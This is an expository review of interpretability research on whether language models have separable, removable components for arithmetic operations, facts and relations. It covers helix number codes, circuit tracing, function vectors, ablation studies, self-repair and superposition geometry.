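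Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether models use the same neurons for an operation when the format of the problem changes. They wrote the same problems as equations, Python code and word problems, and ranked the neurons separately for each format in three Llama models. For every operation, the three rankings agreed most on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and agreed less as more neurons were included. Addition, for example, seems to have a core of neurons that the models use in all three formats, as we'd expect of a reusable operator.

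They also took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. It is limited evidence about the operator, because the activations came from a run that had solved the same problem and may have encoded the answer.

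### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started with how models represent numbers rather than with individual neurons. They found that nine values describe the representation of a number $a$ from 0 to 99 fairly well in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One value is $a$ itself, and the other eight are the sine and cosine of its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this a generalised helix.

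To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix version of the right number's vector, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. For comparison, they repeated the test with the right number's full vector and with a version built from the nine directions along which the vectors vary most.

| Task | Full vector | Helix | Nine directions of most variation |
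|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |

Addition and subtraction evidently use the same helical representation of the operand, as the factored description suggests. Multiplication and division also use it but seem to need something more. Erasing the helix from a number's vector harmed addition about as much as erasing the whole vector.

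The helix has no separate part for any one number, such as 36. It represents all hundred numbers in the same nine dimensions, so removing some of those dimensions would make the representation of every operand less precise. Removing the circle that repeats every 10, which seems to store the last digit, might have less effect than expected, because the circles that repeat every 2 and every 5 together also determine that digit. For example, an even number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 must end in 6.

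Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J combines two helices. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the operands to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$, and MLPs from layer 19 onwards turn it into an answer. Of the 20 most important heads, 11 mainly moved operands, five passed on the answer and four did both. This division, in which heads move the operands and MLPs add them, comes closest to separating operands from the operator. But every prompt passes through the MLPs in layers 14 to 18, so removing them would remove much more than addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that specific computations inside these MLPs carry out the trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate them.

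### One code for the answers to two operations

The number 52 is the answer to both 17 + 35 and 91 − 39. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, tested whether Gemma 4 12B represents it the same way in both cases. At layer 43 of 48, they trained a 22-dimensional subspace for each operation so that swapping its contents between two problems swapped the answers. They then used the addition subspace on subtraction problems and the subtraction subspace on addition problems. The other operation's subspace scored 77.3 percent on average, on a scale where a random subspace scores 0 and the operation's own subspace scores 100 percent.

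Changing the format mattered more than changing the operation. Subspaces found with text scored only 53.2 percent when the model saw a picture of the sum instead, even for the same operation. Rotation and rescaling raised the score to 91.4 percent. So the model arranges numbers in much the same pattern for text and images, but along different directions.

The overlap between addition and subtraction might arise because the model is about to print a digit in both cases. To test this, Juan and colleagues set aside the nine directions that the output layer uses to tell digits apart. The other 13 still encoded the number. When two answers shared a first digit, swapping the contents of those 13 directions left that digit unchanged but changed the next one to match the other answer in 77.6 percent of cases.

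This is good evidence that operations share a code for their results, but it doesn't show where the operation happens, because the intervention comes after the model has computed the answer. Addition and subtraction could use entirely separate components that write to the same subspace, or the same components with the plus or minus sign as an input. In either case, erasing the shared subspace would damage the answers to both.

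The experiment also shows that the helix account explains less of the effect in Gemma than in Llama 3.1 8B. The 11 directions in Gemma's subspace that best fit repeating patterns recovered only 23 percent of the full effect, compared with 84 percent in Llama. Two models that both add two-digit numbers correctly may therefore need different directions removed.

### Two paths to 95

In *Circuit Tracing*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes a single sum, 36 + 59. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that rebuilds their outputs from 30 million features, only a few hundred of which are active on any token. They then worked out which features influenced which others.

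Haiku adds 36 and 59 along several paths at once. One path adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Late features combine the two results into 95. Nothing in the trace resembles carrying a 1. The companion article *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Haiku nevertheless described carrying a 1 when asked how it had got the answer.

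Ameisen and colleagues tested the trace by reversing the sign of groups of features, which is more drastic than setting them to zero. Reversing the features for a last digit in the input suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the approximate path mostly intact. Reversing the approximate features did the opposite. This result has the form of a double dissociation, but the test covered only one sum and held attention fixed. A person might well do sums by getting the last digit and the size right separately, but neither of these functions is an operator or an operand.

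Reversing the "ends in 6" feature made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" feature should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into either number.

The last-digit path depends on features that each respond to one combination of digits, such as 6 and 9. The model needs them for the same reason Ramsey and colleagues' network needed hidden units for combinations of subject and predicate. A feature that only adds a contribution from each operand can't detect "the total is 5", because if it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Features for particular pairs of digits therefore belong to the operator and both operands at once.

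At this level, addition starts to look like a list again, with an entry for each pair of digits. If no other entry were affected, removing the one for 6 and 9 would put at risk 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. It would also affect other tasks. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active when Haiku was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so the year of publication ends in 5. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed Haiku's answer from 1995 to 1998. The feature was also active in tables of astronomical measurements. Deleting it to impair addition would therefore damage dates and timetables as well.

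### Moving an operation with a vector

Swaps are cleaner with words than with numbers. In a prompt that asked for the opposite of "small", Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", and Haiku gave a synonym. When they kept the operation but replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", Haiku gave the opposite of "hot". Both swaps worked in English, French and Chinese, although the synonym features needed six times their normal strength. The operation and the word it acted on could be replaced separately, at least for one small family of prompts.

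Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a more general way to move an operation. They gave GPT-J lists of examples, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed any consistent task. Into this spoiled prompt they inserted one head's average output from the proper prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They did this for every head and over many tasks, and kept the ten heads out of 448 with the largest average effect. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

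$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \text{top ten}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

Adding $v_t$ to the residual stream at the end of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers, often makes the model carry out the task. The table gives percent accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, French translation and naming a country's capital. It covers only questions that the model could answer when given ten proper examples.

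| | No examples | Shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 39.1 |
| GPT-J with the function vector | 57.5 | 90.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 70B with the function vector | 83.8 | 96.5 |

The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x', means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 1.5 percent of the time without the vector and 55.2 percent with it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) built function vectors for 40 tasks from the top 2 percent of heads and restored performance in most models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a related technique that takes the vector from the residual stream rather than from selected heads. In GPT-J, a simple average of residual-stream vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples to only 9.5 percent.

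A function vector is an operator in the sense that it is the same for every operand. It can map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo even when the prompt doesn't mention capitals. This fits Rohweder and colleagues' finding that the constant term of an LRE, which is also the same for every subject, carries most of the information about the relation.

But the vector doesn't perform the operation itself. Todd and colleagues found that adding it in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the layers after it have to perform the operation. They compare the vector to a reference to a function in a computer program. The vector for "capital of" would then be like the selector in geometric storage, which picks out an answer that the network stores elsewhere. Injecting it shows that the network can respond to a portable signal for "capital of", but not that the components that respond are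 separate from those for languages or currencies.

Removing the heads that carry the signal is unlikely to isolate one operation, because Todd and colleagues chose them for their average effect across all the tasks. Erasing the direction of a single function vector is a more promising test. If erasing the capitals vector stopped the model from naming capitals but not from translating, and erasing the translation vector did the reverse, the two signals would be separable. Even then, the model might still name capitals when a prompt asked for them in words, by a route that doesn't use the vector.

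## Removing neurons and attention heads

Researchers have run the largest removal experiments at two scales. Han and colleagues removed neurons that serve a whole kind of reasoning, such as formal or social reasoning, while Elhelo and colleagues searched for components that serve one fact in one question format. Addition and "capital of" fall between these scales. Both groups found fairly separable parts, but the parts that serve single facts are so narrow that they look more like entries in a list than operators or operands.

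### Removing a kind of reasoning

Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain. A physical task might be to judge whether a rubber duck floats or sinks, and a social one to judge how somebody feels after losing a competition. The six models had between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters, and their average accuracy in each domain was between 81 and 85 percent.

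Each prompt had a twin with a different right answer, such as 86 + 16 for 86 + 15. The experimenters gave every neuron a score for each task:

$$\left(z^{\text{original}} - z^{\text{twin}}\right) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's activation, and $m$ measures how strongly the model favors the original prompt's answer over the twin's. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the twins and the answer is sensitive to that activation. For each task, they kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons, or about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model.

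They then tested the model on one task while setting the neurons for a different task to the values those neurons would have had on the twin prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table breaks this down.

| Domain | Its own neurons removed: drop on its tasks | Its own neurons removed: drop on other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons removed: drop on its tasks |
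|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

This is a double dissociation between domains, though the differences for social reasoning were not statistically significant. Han and colleagues excluded tests that removed a task's own neurons, so the first column of figures shows only the damage to related tasks. For example, the neurons for an arithmetic task also matter for logic or code.

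Two controls make it unlikely that the division comes only from the wording of the tasks. One repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. Language separated from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another. GPT-2 answered both twins correctly in 77 percent of language pairs but in only 3 to 9 percent of reasoning pairs, usually because it chose the same answer for both. But GPT-2 is also 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so this comparison can't show whether the division depends on ability or size.

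For the other control, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Groups based on shared neurons scored 0.78. Groups based on prompt meaning, measured with a model built to compare sentences, scored 0.39, and groups based on Qwen2.5-32B's input embeddings scored 0.04.

The division between domains appeared with all three replacement methods, but the damage varied a lot. In Qwen2.5-32B, setting the neurons for a formal task to their values on the twin prompt lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points. Setting them to their averages lowered it by 8.0 points, and setting them to zero by 6.2. The 32.9-point drop is partly due to misleading information from the twin prompt. Removing a separable component should also remove its function, but the model could still do most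 of the tasks after the neurons were set to their averages or to zero.

Removing more neurons does more damage but is less selective. When Han and colleagues removed the top 5 percent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 percent in the same model, again using values from the twin prompt, the drop within a domain rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points, and the drop in other domains rose from 2.0 to 16.6 points.

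The domains are also much broader than single operators. Addition and subtraction appear in the same tasks, so the results can't show whether removing one would leave the other intact. The twins in the arithmetic tasks keep the operation and change only a number, so a neuron that carried only the plus sign would score zero.

### A community of heads that copies

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, grouped attention heads without reference to any task. Two heads can communicate directly if the earlier one writes to the residual stream in directions that the later one reads. For a writer with matrix $W$ and a reader with matrix $R$, the strength of the match is

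$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\, \lVert W \rVert}$$

where the double bars denote the overall size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). $C$ is close to 1 if the writer puts most of its output where the reader is most sensitive, and 0 if the reader picks up none of it. A clustering algorithm used the strongest matches to sort most of GPT-2 small's 144 heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

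This kind of copying is an operator that applies to any token. To measure it, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again. The intact model could not predict the first block but predicted the second almost perfectly. The table shows how much of that improvement disappeared when Wang replaced the outputs of various heads with their averages. For comparison, the last column gives the median for five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

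| Heads removed | Number | Copying lost (%) | Copying lost with random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8 | 0.5 |
| One head that attends to the previous token | 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| The other heads in the community | 24 | 13.5 | 5.6 |
| The previous-token head and those 24 | 25 | 72.9 | 2.8 |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7 | 1.9 |

Removing the previous-token head alone had almost no effect on copying, and removing the other 24 heads reduced it less than removing one of the random sets, which eliminated 36.1 percent. Removing all 25 together eliminated most of the copying. An investigator who tested only the two groups separately would have concluded that neither mattered much. The contrast was even greater in GPT-2 medium, where removing the five induction heads eliminated 4.7 percent of the copying and removing their community of 47 heads eliminated 93.4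 percent.

So the community is necessary for copying, but the evidence that it is specific to copying is weaker. Removing it raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats (a unit of prediction error), compared with 0.09 for removing the five induction heads. Some of that increase may come from lost copying, since ordinary text contains repetition. But the community also contains two of the three heads that earlier researchers identified as supplying the recipient's name in sentences about one person giving something to another. Wang removed only this community, because its function was already known, so the experiment can't show a double dissociation, which would also require that removing a different community impair another ability and spare copying.

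In larger models the communities can be very big. The one in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, or 43 percent. Removing it destroyed 97.1 percent of the copying, while removing an equally large random set of heads from outside it destroyed 2.9 percent, so the boundary is meaningful. But a community that large is of little use to an engineer who wants to delete one operation.

### Backups and self-repair

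The heads in Wang's table may all have been contributing to copying from the start, with more capacity than the task needed. Removing a component can also change how the rest of the network behaves. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer changed its output to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so could be expected to produce backups.

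*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text. It compared what a head's own output adds to a token's score, called its direct effect, with how much that score changes when the head is removed. If a head adds 2 to the score of "Paris", and removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up 1.5. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, including heads in the last layer. No later head or MLP can compensate for those, so the change presumably comes from the final rescaling of the vector before the unembedding. The repair was imperfect, and removing a head still usually lowered the score a little.

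Self-repair makes a part look less necessary than it is in the intact network. It can also make a removal look more specific than it is, because other parts may take over a function that normally uses the removed part. Some of the small losses across domains that Han and colleagues found could therefore hide shared neurons. Their overlap figures are a partial check because they come from the intact network, and they agree with the removal results. Of all the neurons in the top 0.1 percent for either of two tasks, an average of 12.9 percent were in the top 0.1 percent for both when the tasks shared a domain, and 3.0 percent when they did not.

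Experimenters can check for compensation more directly by comparing the loss after a removal with the removed part's direct effect, or by holding later components at their values from the intact run so that they can't change in response, much as Meng and colleagues held the MLPs fixed in causal tracing. They can also remove the likely backups at the same time, as Wang did, which works whether the backups were active all along or only after the first part was removed.

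### One fact in one question format

Elhelo and colleagues tested whether a model stores each fact once and uses that copy in every question format. If so, a model that correctly completes "The capital city of France is" and can handle multiple-choice questions in general should also pick Paris from a list of cities. They tracked 230 facts in six formats through 105 checkpoints (saved copies from successive stages of training) of OLMo 3 7B. In 47.9 percent of the 1,031 cases that could test the prediction, the model had not learned the fact in the new format by the expected checkpoint. The figure was 50.3 percent in a model with 32 billion parameters.

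These failures are weaker evidence against a single store than they first appear. The experimenters counted a model as competent in a format once it reliably answered a quarter of the questions, so it could still fail on the other three quarters for reasons unrelated to storage. The results also depended heavily on which format came first. Facts the model could already use to complete a sentence carried over to other formats in 62 to 94 percent of cases. Facts it knew only from choosing between options carried over in 3 to 42 percent, excluding true-or-false questions, where the rates were higher. Choosing Paris over Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia takes less knowledge than producing "Paris" unaided, so a single store that held the fact only weakly would explain many of these cases.

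Elhelo and colleagues therefore looked for the parts themselves. They trained a mask for each combination of fact and format, which marks every neuron and attention head in the model as kept or removed. Training minimised a sum of four penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{necessity}} + L_{\text{sufficiency}} + L_{\text{specificity}} + \beta L_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The necessity penalty is low if removing the chosen components makes the right answer no more likely than chance. The sufficiency penalty is low if restoring them brings the right answer back when placeholder letters have replaced "France" in the prompt. The specificity penalty rises if either intervention affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format. The sparsity penalty keeps the number of chosen components small, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

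For official languages in OLMo 2 7B, removing the components cut accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. Restoring the components recovered 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. The other relations and models, including Gemma 2 27B, showed the same pattern, although one of Gemma's fill-in-the-blank masks also recovered 45 percent of the accuracy on open questions.

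An example with 30 countries and five formats shows why this looks like a list. A factored model would need 35 parts, one for each country's capital and one for each format. Removing the part for France's capital should make the model fail on that capital in all five formats, and removing the multiple-choice part should make it fail on all 30 countries in that format. The masks instead pick out 150 parts, each of which affects one country in one format. By Evans's criterion, which asks whether related abilities share a cause, the model would have five separate pieces of knowledge that Paris is the capital of France, and its full list would have 150 entries, compared with 30 in a plain list of facts.

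Elhelo and colleagues considered whether the masks might be removing something that reads the fact rather than the fact itself. Their results rule out a general reader for multiple-choice questions, because removing it would affect every country. The masks could still be removing a reader that serves only France's capital in multiple-choice questions. But such a reader would contain information about which fact it serves, so Elhelo and colleagues see little difference between calling it a reader and calling it storage. The difference would still matter to an engineer if the information that France's capital is Paris survived elsewhere.

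The experiments provide less evidence about relations and subjects. The other facts that a mask had to protect all came from the same relation as the removed fact. Elhelo and colleagues did not check whether removing France's capital in one format also damaged the model's knowledge of France's official language, except through some control questions in the two-step reasoning tests.

### What a search for specific parts can miss

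The specificity penalty steers the search away from components whose removal would affect other formats. The search would therefore tend to leave out a neuron that helped the model recall France's capital in all five formats, and the finished mask would contain few shared components even if the model relied on many. This may be why some removals had only a modest effect. Formats that asked the model to judge a statement or choose between options were harder to isolate than formats that asked it to produce an answer, averaging 0.21 against 0.11 on a scale where 0 means a perfectly clean removal.

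A mask can be specific even when none of its components is. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to the score of "Paris" in open questions, but in multiple-choice questions one adds 1 and the other subtracts 1. Removing either neuron changes the score in both formats. Removing both lowers the score by 4 in open questions and leaves it unchanged in multiple-choice questions. In a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons and a few dozen facts to protect, a search can select from an enormous number of such combinations.

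Elhelo and colleagues answer that they tested the masks on wordings and facts that the search had not used. This rules out masks that work only for particular sentences, but not the case of the two neurons in the example, whose effects would cancel just as well in a new wording. They also dropped a rule that had prevented masks for the same fact from sharing components, and the masks still overlapped very little. For a typical pair of formats, about 5 percent of the neurons that appeared in either mask appeared in both. Random sets from the same layers would share 0.4 percent, so there is a small shared core.

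Low overlap between formats would be more informative if we knew how much two searches for the same fact in the same format would overlap. If the second search found different neurons that worked equally well, we could infer little about formats from the low overlap between them. Elhelo and colleagues suggest a version of this control for future work, with a second search that excludes everything the first one found. Another useful control would reverse the specificity penalty by rewarding masks that remove France's capital in all formats at once without affecting other countries. If small masks could do that too, the network would have a shared part for the fact, and the original masks would partly reflect the search objective.

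Their experiment with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, comes close to testing the masks on a format not covered by the search, which required them to be specific only when the model answered directly. For landmarks and their countries in Gemma 2 9B, the experimenters asked questions in one format and removed the components for another, choosing the one whose removal did the most damage. Direct answers lost at most 8 percent of their accuracy, but answers after written reasoning lost between 11 and 31 percent.

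Elhelo and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning draws on versions of a fact stored for several formats. We would also expect this result if the masks contained shared machinery whose effects happened to cancel in direct answers. Damage could also build up over the many tokens of a written argument. Whichever explanation is right, the masks are less specific than they seem from the direct answers.

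Reasoning also undid much of the intended damage. When the experimenters removed the components for the format in the question, the accuracy of direct answers fell by 20 to 72 percent, but accuracy after reasoning fell by only 12 to 30 percent. A developer who tried to delete a dangerous fact this way and tested only direct answers would overestimate how much they had removed.

The coarser experiments avoid a biased search. Han and colleagues ranked neurons by their importance for one task, with no reward for sparing other tasks, and Wang chose the heads based on their weights before measuring what they did. The selectivity of these removals is therefore a finding about the models, whereas the masks were selective partly because the experimenters required it.

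### Activations the model has never met

A removal can also disrupt later layers by giving them a vector unlike any that occurred in training. Such disruption should damage unrelated abilities too, so the natural controls are testing unrelated tasks and removing random sets of the same size. Wang's random removals did little harm in GPT-2, but in GPT-Neo, removing random sets of 32 heads from outside the community reduced copying by 63.5 percent. Wang sensibly treats GPT-Neo as a caveat rather than as evidence.

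In Han and colleagues' experiment, removing the same number of neurons from other domains serves as the control, and it did little damage. In Elhelo and colleagues' experiment, the control is the other facts in the same format, which stayed nearly intact. In formats with a choice of answers, Elhelo and colleagues also trained the masks to raise the probability of the wrong options, so that the model would give a different answer instead of breaking down.

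These controls work less well against a narrower version of the problem, in which a trained mask might find a combination of zeros that pushes the model away from one particular answer without removing whatever stored it. Elhelo and colleagues set components to zero both in training the masks and in testing them for necessity, so a mask could exploit an effect specific to zeros. Testing the same masks with average values would be a simple check, and the gap between 32.9 and 8.0 points in Qwen2.5-32B shows how much the replacement value can matter. Their sufficiency test helps somewhat, because it restores activations from an ordinary run of the model.

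### Opposite losses in a network without modules

Malharin and colleagues, whose damaged networks did worse on either abstract or concrete words, built on a 1995 study by David Plaut. Plaut's network mapped the letters of 40 words to their meanings and then to their sounds. It also had "clean-up" units, which fed back into the units for meaning and helped them settle on the right pattern. The network had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words. But Bullinaria (2005) reports in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that cutting connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words.

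This happened because each concrete word was represented with more features of meaning than an abstract one. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the extra features let concrete words make better use of the feedback connections, so they depended less on the connections that carried information forward. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but in different proportions.

Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mainly about the word "module", since the two places Plaut damaged did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. For removing a function, how much a part contributes to each function matters more than whether it is called a module. A part that contributes 60 percent to one function and 40 percent to another can produce half of a double dissociation, but removing it would be a poor way to delete either function. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the effect on other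 domains was much smaller than in this example, at least for language and formal reasoning. Removing neurons for a language task reduced accuracy on other language tasks 44 times as much as on tasks in other domains.

Small networks can also produce double dissociations by accident. In a network with few hidden units, a single unit can contribute more to an output than all the others combined, so removing it can change individual answers in either direction. Bullinaria reports that these dissociations disappeared as networks grew, and that avoiding them can take tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. In the larger networks, damage to any part affected the irregular and rarer items first. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism, where apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve of results. Such accidents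 are unlikely to explain the results of Han and colleagues, who tested 2,070 pairs of tasks and found a similar pattern of damage in all six models.

The last column of the table of domains also shows that formal reasoning lost only 1.9 points when the neurons of other domains were removed, so it was not simply more fragile than the rest.

Plaut's example suggests a rival explanation that these controls don't exclude. The concrete and abstract words differed in a property unrelated to modules for either, and the four domains may also differ in such a property, such as the kind of answer they call for. Many of the formal tasks end in a number, while social tasks often end in an emotion and language tasks in a word with the right grammatical ending. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token before the answer, where neurons that favour some numbers over others would matter for many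 formal tasks and few others. They tested the similarity of the prompts but not of the answers. Rewriting the tasks so that every domain used the same answers, such as yes and no, would show how much of the division remains.

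## Superposition and separable subspaces

Neurons may be the wrong unit to remove. If the network represents "capital of" as a direction across a thousand neurons, removing that direction might work much better than zeroing any of those neurons. How much better depends on what else the network represents in the same space.

### Distributed, superposed and modular

Distribution, superposition and modularity are easy to confuse. A representation is distributed if the network spreads one feature over many neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, count features as superposed if their directions overlap but a reader can still recover each one. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. A network is modular with respect to two functions if it has a separable component for each. Saha and colleagues stress that the first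 two properties describe how a network encodes features, and that neither determines whether a removal can be selective.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to hold two numbers, $x$ for naming capitals and $y$ for naming official languages. The simplest arrangement gives each number its own neuron. Rotating that arrangement by 45 degrees gives activations of

$$n_1 = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt{2}}$$

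Later layers can recover $x$ as $(n_1+n_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $y$ as $(n_1-n_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so the rotation loses no information. The table shows the values they compute after various removals when $x$ is 3 and $y$ is 1.

| Removed | $x$ (capitals) | $y$ (languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 |
| First neuron | 1 | −1 |
| Second neuron | 2 | 2 |
| The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 1 |
| The direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 3 | 0 |

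As in Smolensky's example of John and Mary, zeroing either neuron corrupts both numbers, but removing one number's direction erases only that number. The layer is distributed and modular, but not superposed, because the two directions are still at right angles.

Conversely, features can be superposed without being distributed. A single neuron could represent capitals with positive activations and languages with negative ones. Each feature uses only that neuron, but the two share it, so zeroing the neuron removes both.

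A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is weak evidence of superposition, because a rotation also produces such neurons, and chance can too. Shi and colleagues describe models that had enough neurons for every feature to have its own, but the random starting weights led several features to share one. Nobody has measured how much superposition, rotation and chance each contribute to such neurons in a trained language model.

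### Why features overlap

Overlap between features can reduce errors. Suppose one neuron has to represent two independent features, each of which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If the neuron represents only the first feature, the network misses the second whenever it is on, for an average squared error of $p$. If the first feature instead adds 1 to the neuron and the second subtracts 1, the network can recover the first from positive values and the second from negative values. It then makes errors only when both features are on and cancel out. This happens with probability $p^2$ and produces two errors, for an average squared error of $2p^2$. For features that are on 1 percent of the time, the error falls from 0.01 to 0.0002.

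Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds arrangements like this. Their network squeezes a list of features $x$ into a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and a negative $b$ also suppresses small positive outputs caused by overlap. With 20 features and five dimensions, the model without ReLU always represented only the five most important features. The model with ReLU did the same when every feature was active on every input. As the features became rarer, it began to represent more than five, at first by pointing pairs of features in opposite directions.

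In a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Many of these groups lay at right angles to one another, so a feature interfered only with the others in its group. This makes it natural to remove such a group as a unit. For example, deleting the plane of a pentagon would erase its five features and leave the features outside it intact.

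But the features in a group need not have anything in common. The 400 features were independent and interchangeable. In real data, the features best suited to share a dimension are those that seldom occur together, because they rarely interfere. For example, "capital of" and "plays the instrument" seldom matter at the same token, so a network could well store them in opposite directions. Erasing one would then erase the other.

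Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this neat geometry is specific to their toy model. Shi and colleagues mention a similar model, trained on a different objective, that tends to form one large block of overlapping features instead of small groups. In such a model, no small set of directions would be free of interference from the rest.

### The cost of removing a direction

Take three features whose directions are unit vectors $u$, $v$ and $w$ at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. To remove $u$, an investigator subtracts from each activation vector $h$ its component along $u$, leaving $h - (h \cdot u)\,u$. If only $v$ is active, its reading afterwards is

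$$v \cdot \big(v - (v \cdot u)\,u\big) = 1 - (v \cdot u)^2 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.75$$

Each remaining feature keeps 75 percent of its readout when it is active alone. When both are active together, their readouts fall to zero, because the three vectors sum to zero. This means $v + w = -u$, so removing the direction of $u$ removes the entire activation. The intact network would have read $v$ and $w$ at 0.5 each.

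The investigator can instead use a nonlinear removal, subtracting the component along $u$ only when it is positive. This leaves $v$ and $w$ unaffected, because their components along $u$ are negative. The method works perfectly for inputs with one active feature, but it no longer removes a subspace. It amounts to adding a small circuit that detects $u$ and cancels it.

No arrangement can avoid the cost of an ordinary removal altogether. Shi and colleagues review a classical bound on the overlap between $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, which implies that the average squared overlap between two of them is at least

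$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}$$

For three vectors in a plane this is 1/4, so the triangle is as good as possible. For very many features it approaches $1/d$, which is also the average for random directions, since the squares of a unit vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1. Removing $k$ directions therefore reduces the squared length of each remaining random feature, and its reading, by a fraction of about $k/d$.

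In GPT-J, which has 4,096 dimensions, removing one direction would make the other features lose about 0.02 percent each on average. Even the most affected of a million random features would lose only about 0.6 percent. The average loss would rise to 2.4 percent if 100 directions were removed and 24 percent if 1,000 were. Superposition is thus a minor obstacle to deleting one fact or relation, but a serious one to deleting a large body of knowledge.

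Real features are not random, however. Related features probably overlap more than unrelated ones, as the interchangeable matrices for capitals and largest cities suggest. If so, removing one feature would mainly damage related features, and a test on unrelated subjects would miss most of the damage.

Superposition also makes it harder to check that a feature has been removed. In the example of two features on one neuron, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly. So even if a linear probe performs badly after a removal, later layers may still be able to read the feature.

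All this assumes that the investigator knows the directions. In a language model, the investigator has to estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders can split one feature of the model into several. Autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score is poor evidence that the directions are the ones the model uses.

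### Computing with shared neurons

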